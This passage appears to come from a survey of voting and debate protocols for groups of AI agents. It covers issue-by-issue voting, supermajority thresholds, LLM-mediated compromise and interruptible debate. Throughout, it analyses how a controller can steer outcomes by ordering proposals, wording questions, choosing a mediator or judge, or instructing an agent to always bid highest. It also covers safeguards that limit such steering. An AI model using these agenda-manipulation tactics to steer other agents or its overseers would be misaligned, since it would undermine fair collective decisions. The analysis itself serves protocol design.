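Most drafts differ in more than length, so McKelvey's theorem applies. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered committees that vote on one dimension at a time. Suppose three agents decide how many paragraphs a report should devote to a drug's benefits and how many to its risks. Their ideals are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the same points from which a controller led myopic voters to (6.7, 6.7). When they vote on benefits alone, their ideals are 0, 4 and 0, so the middle value,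 0, wins. The vote on risks also gives 0. The result is (0, 0) whichever question comes first, because no agent's ideal answer to one question depends on the answer to the other.

No change to a single question can overturn this result. A proposal to add two paragraphs on benefits gets only the vote of the agent that wants four. But a package with two paragraphs on each topic wins two votes to one, because it brings the draft closer to both (4, 0) and (0, 4). If the rules allow such packages, the committee is voting on whole drafts again and the controller regains its power. The protocol therefore has to reject any proposal that changes the answers to two questions, even if a majority supports it.

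Whoever words the questions also gains power. Suppose the same three agents vote first on the total number of paragraphs and then on how many more paragraphs should cover benefits than risks. Their ideal totals are 0, 4 and 4, so the total is 4. Their ideal differences are 0, 4 and −4, so the difference is 0. The report now has two paragraphs on each topic instead of none, although no agent's preferences changed and every agent voted honestly.

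Questions with logical links bring the order effect back. *The Condorcet set*, a study of majority voting on connected yes-or-no questions, considers a procedure in which the majority decides each question unless earlier answers force the opposite. Suppose three agents vote on whether a software fault is serious, whether a serious fault requires postponing the release, and whether to postpone:

| Agent | Is the fault serious? | Does a serious fault require postponement? | Postpone? |
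|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers are inconsistent when taken together. If the agents answer the questions from left to right, their first two answers force them to postpone. If they vote on postponement first, they release the software and must give up one of the other two majority answers. According to *The Condorcet set*, a version of McKelvey's theorem holds for some groups of connected questions.

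The controller may also be able to leave a question out. Barberà Sàndez and Gerber found in *Deciding on what to Decide* that under sequential rules a chair can sometimes keep certain issues from coming to a vote.

### Higher thresholds

A protocol can make the default harder to replace by requiring more than a simple majority. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, showed that when drafts vary along d dimensions, at least one draft is guaranteed to be unbeatable if and only if replacing a draft takes more than d/(d + 1) of the votes. The threshold is more than half in one dimension, more than two thirds in two and more than three quarters in three. The result assumes that the drafts form a bounded region without gaps and that preferences are continuous and convex, so that a blend of two drafts is never worse for an agent than both of them.

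On small panels, this threshold is close to unanimity. With two dimensions, five agents need four votes to change the draft, and three agents need all three. In the example with benefits and risks, a unanimity rule prevents any change to a draft inside the triangle formed by the three ideals, because any change would move the draft further from at least one ideal. The order of proposals then matters much less, but whoever writes the first draft can pick any point in the triangle, and the draft will stay there.

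Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that a 64 percent threshold can make the average of the voters' ideals unbeatable in any number of dimensions. The result requires very many voters who care only about distance from their ideals, and those ideals must be spread smoothly over a region, not in separate clusters. A 1991 paper relaxed these conditions considerably, but three agents still don't meet them. In the same example, the average ideal is 1.33 paragraphs on each topic, but two of the three agents, or 67 percent, prefer 1.5 on each. Adding copies of the same three agents wouldn't help, because their ideals would form three clusters.

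Raising the threshold can also increase the controller's power. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, compared thresholds for foresighted voters. One of their examples matches the software memos with two more agents, one sharing agent 1's ranking and the other agent 2's. In each vote, the draft that comes later on the list wins unless the earlier one gets the required number of votes. The controller sets the order:

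| Votes required, out of five | Memos the controller can get |
|---|---|
| Three | Release now, small group first, postpone |
| Four | Release now, small group first |
| Five | Release now, small group first, postpone |

With four votes required, the controller cannot make "postpone" win, because four of the five agents prefer "small group first" to it. With five required, no memo can beat another, so the last memo on the list always survives, and the controller can get its favorite by putting it last.

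Barberà and Gerber proved that, of all voting thresholds, a simple majority makes the order irrelevant for the most combinations of rankings. When the order can matter, no threshold always gives the controller the fewest options. For amendments, unanimity always gives the controller at least as many options as any other threshold. Legislatures usually vote on the existing text last. If the agents in the example did the same under a unanimity rule, the existing memo would survive whatever the order of the other versions, so the controller couldn't affect the outcome, but no change could pass either.

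### A final vote against the original

A simpler safeguard is to end with a vote between the surviving draft and the original. In the four-draft example, the controller can still lead myopic voters from z through y and x to w, but all three then vote to restore z. If the process stops at x, z wins by two votes to one. Only y would beat z in the final vote, so the final draft must be y or z.

In general, the final draft is either the original or one that a majority prefers to it. With myopic voters, a controller can therefore get only new text that it could have passed in a single vote. When drafts vary by degrees, the final vote undoes most of the damage from long sequences. In the example where four votes moved the draft 7.8 units from the center of the yolk, a draft that wins the final vote can be at most 2.6 units away.

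The guarantee costs one more vote, but it leaves the controller several ways to influence the result:

- If several drafts beat the original, the controller can still choose among them. A very bad original makes this easy, because almost anything beats it.
- A controller that likes the original can lead the agents to w and let the final vote restore z, even though a majority prefers y to z.
- If each session's result becomes the original for the next session, the controller can get y in one session, x in the next and w in the third. Every final vote passes. Comparing the draft with the very first text would prevent this, but that text may be badly out of date.

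Agents also have to see whole texts in the final vote, because if they see only the last change, they can't notice what the draft has lost since the beginning. As in the swap test, they should compare the two texts in both orders.

### Compromise without a single proposer

In a 2021 model by Edith Elkind and colleagues, agents form groups around drafts until one group has a majority. Each agent starts alone with its own text. It joins another group only if that group's draft is closer to its ideal than the original text is and the group is already at least as large as the one it is leaving. Agents from several groups can also leave to form a new one if it is larger than any of the groups they left.

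These rules ensure that the process stops. For five agents, the group sizes might be 2, 2, 1, listed from largest to smallest. If an agent moves from one pair to the other, the list becomes 3, 1, 1. Every permitted move raises the first number that changes, so no earlier list can return. Five agents have only seven possible lists, so they can make at most six moves. But the process may stop without a majority, because the groups can remain at 2, 2, 1 if nobody prefers another group's draft to the original.

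The model has no method for producing compromise drafts. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, extended the model to text by adding a mediator. The mediator picks two groups, has GPT-3.5 write ten sentences that combine their positions, and offers the one closest in an embedding space to the groups' average, weighted by group size. In this version, agents may also join smaller groups or accept a proposal partly at random.

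In simulations about how to deal with global warming, three versions of the mediator took 4.8 to 5.5 steps on average to find a sentence with majority support. Writing one candidate instead of ten raised the average to 7.5, and offering a random sentence raised it to 41.8. These simulations must have used few agents, because 1,000 agents who start out separate need at least 499 steps to form a majority by merging two groups at a time. When agents strictly followed distance and groups could block their members from leaving, some runs found no majority within 10,000 steps.

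Using these distances to represent preferences is a strong assumption, since "we should expand nuclear power" and "we should not expand nuclear power" may lie close together in that space. The mediator also has some of a controller's power. In an example from Briman and colleagues, the mediator offers a compromise to agents B and C. They accept, and the process ends because two of the three agents form a majority. A compromise between A and B could also have won, so the outcome depends on which pair the mediator approaches first.

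### Letting agents bid for the next turn

The agents can also decide among themselves who speaks next. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026), three Llama-3.1-8B agents debated 1,000 MMLU questions. Under one rule, agents spoke in a fixed order. Under another, each agent rated the urgency of speaking from 0 to 9, and the agent with the highest rating among those that wanted to speak went next. A third rule added interruptions. The program revealed a speech one sentence at a time and discarded the rest if another agent cut in. Every debate ended after 500 tokens of speech, and the majority answer won.

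The researchers assigned starting answers so that either one or two of the agents began with a wrong answer. The percentages of debates that ended on the right answer were:

| Agents wrong at the start | Fixed order | Bidding | Bidding with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 37.2 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| One of three | 68.7 | 73.8 | 79.2 |

The fixed order always put the agents with wrong answers first, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of bidding. A fixed order that began with a correct agent might have done better. Adding interruptions to bidding raised accuracy by a further 5 to 6 points, and this comparison is more informative because both rules used bids. When two agents started out wrong, 15.2 percent of interruptions led a listener to correct its answer and 7.1 percent led one to abandon a right answer. Interruptions worked best early on. After about 300 tokens,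 interruptions by agents with wrong answers succeeded more often than interruptions by agents with right answers.

When only one agent starts out wrong, an immediate vote is always right, while even the best debate rule gets about 21 percent of those questions wrong. When two start out wrong, an immediate vote can't produce a correct majority. If both figures hold, debate with interruptions beats an immediate vote only when fewer than about 70 percent of the groups that disagree start with a correct majority.

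Bidding also changes what a controller has to manipulate. The agents rate their own urgency, and Kimura and colleagues did not check how well these ratings match an agent's chance of being right. A controller that writes the instructions can tell its favored agent to bid 9 every time.

A judge can also set the order. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three agents forecast how 20 economic events would affect inflation, with five runs of each event. After the first round, a judge model ranked the agents. Higher-ranked agents were then more likely to speak early, and the lowest-ranked one had to stay silent. The agents' forecasts converged more than when the order was random and everyone spoke, by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all disagreement disappeared.

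The study measured agreement but not forecast accuracy, and removing an agent with an unusual view may be enough to increase agreement. The judge's ranking determines who speaks early and who loses a turn, so a controller can influence both by choosing the judge or writing its instructions.
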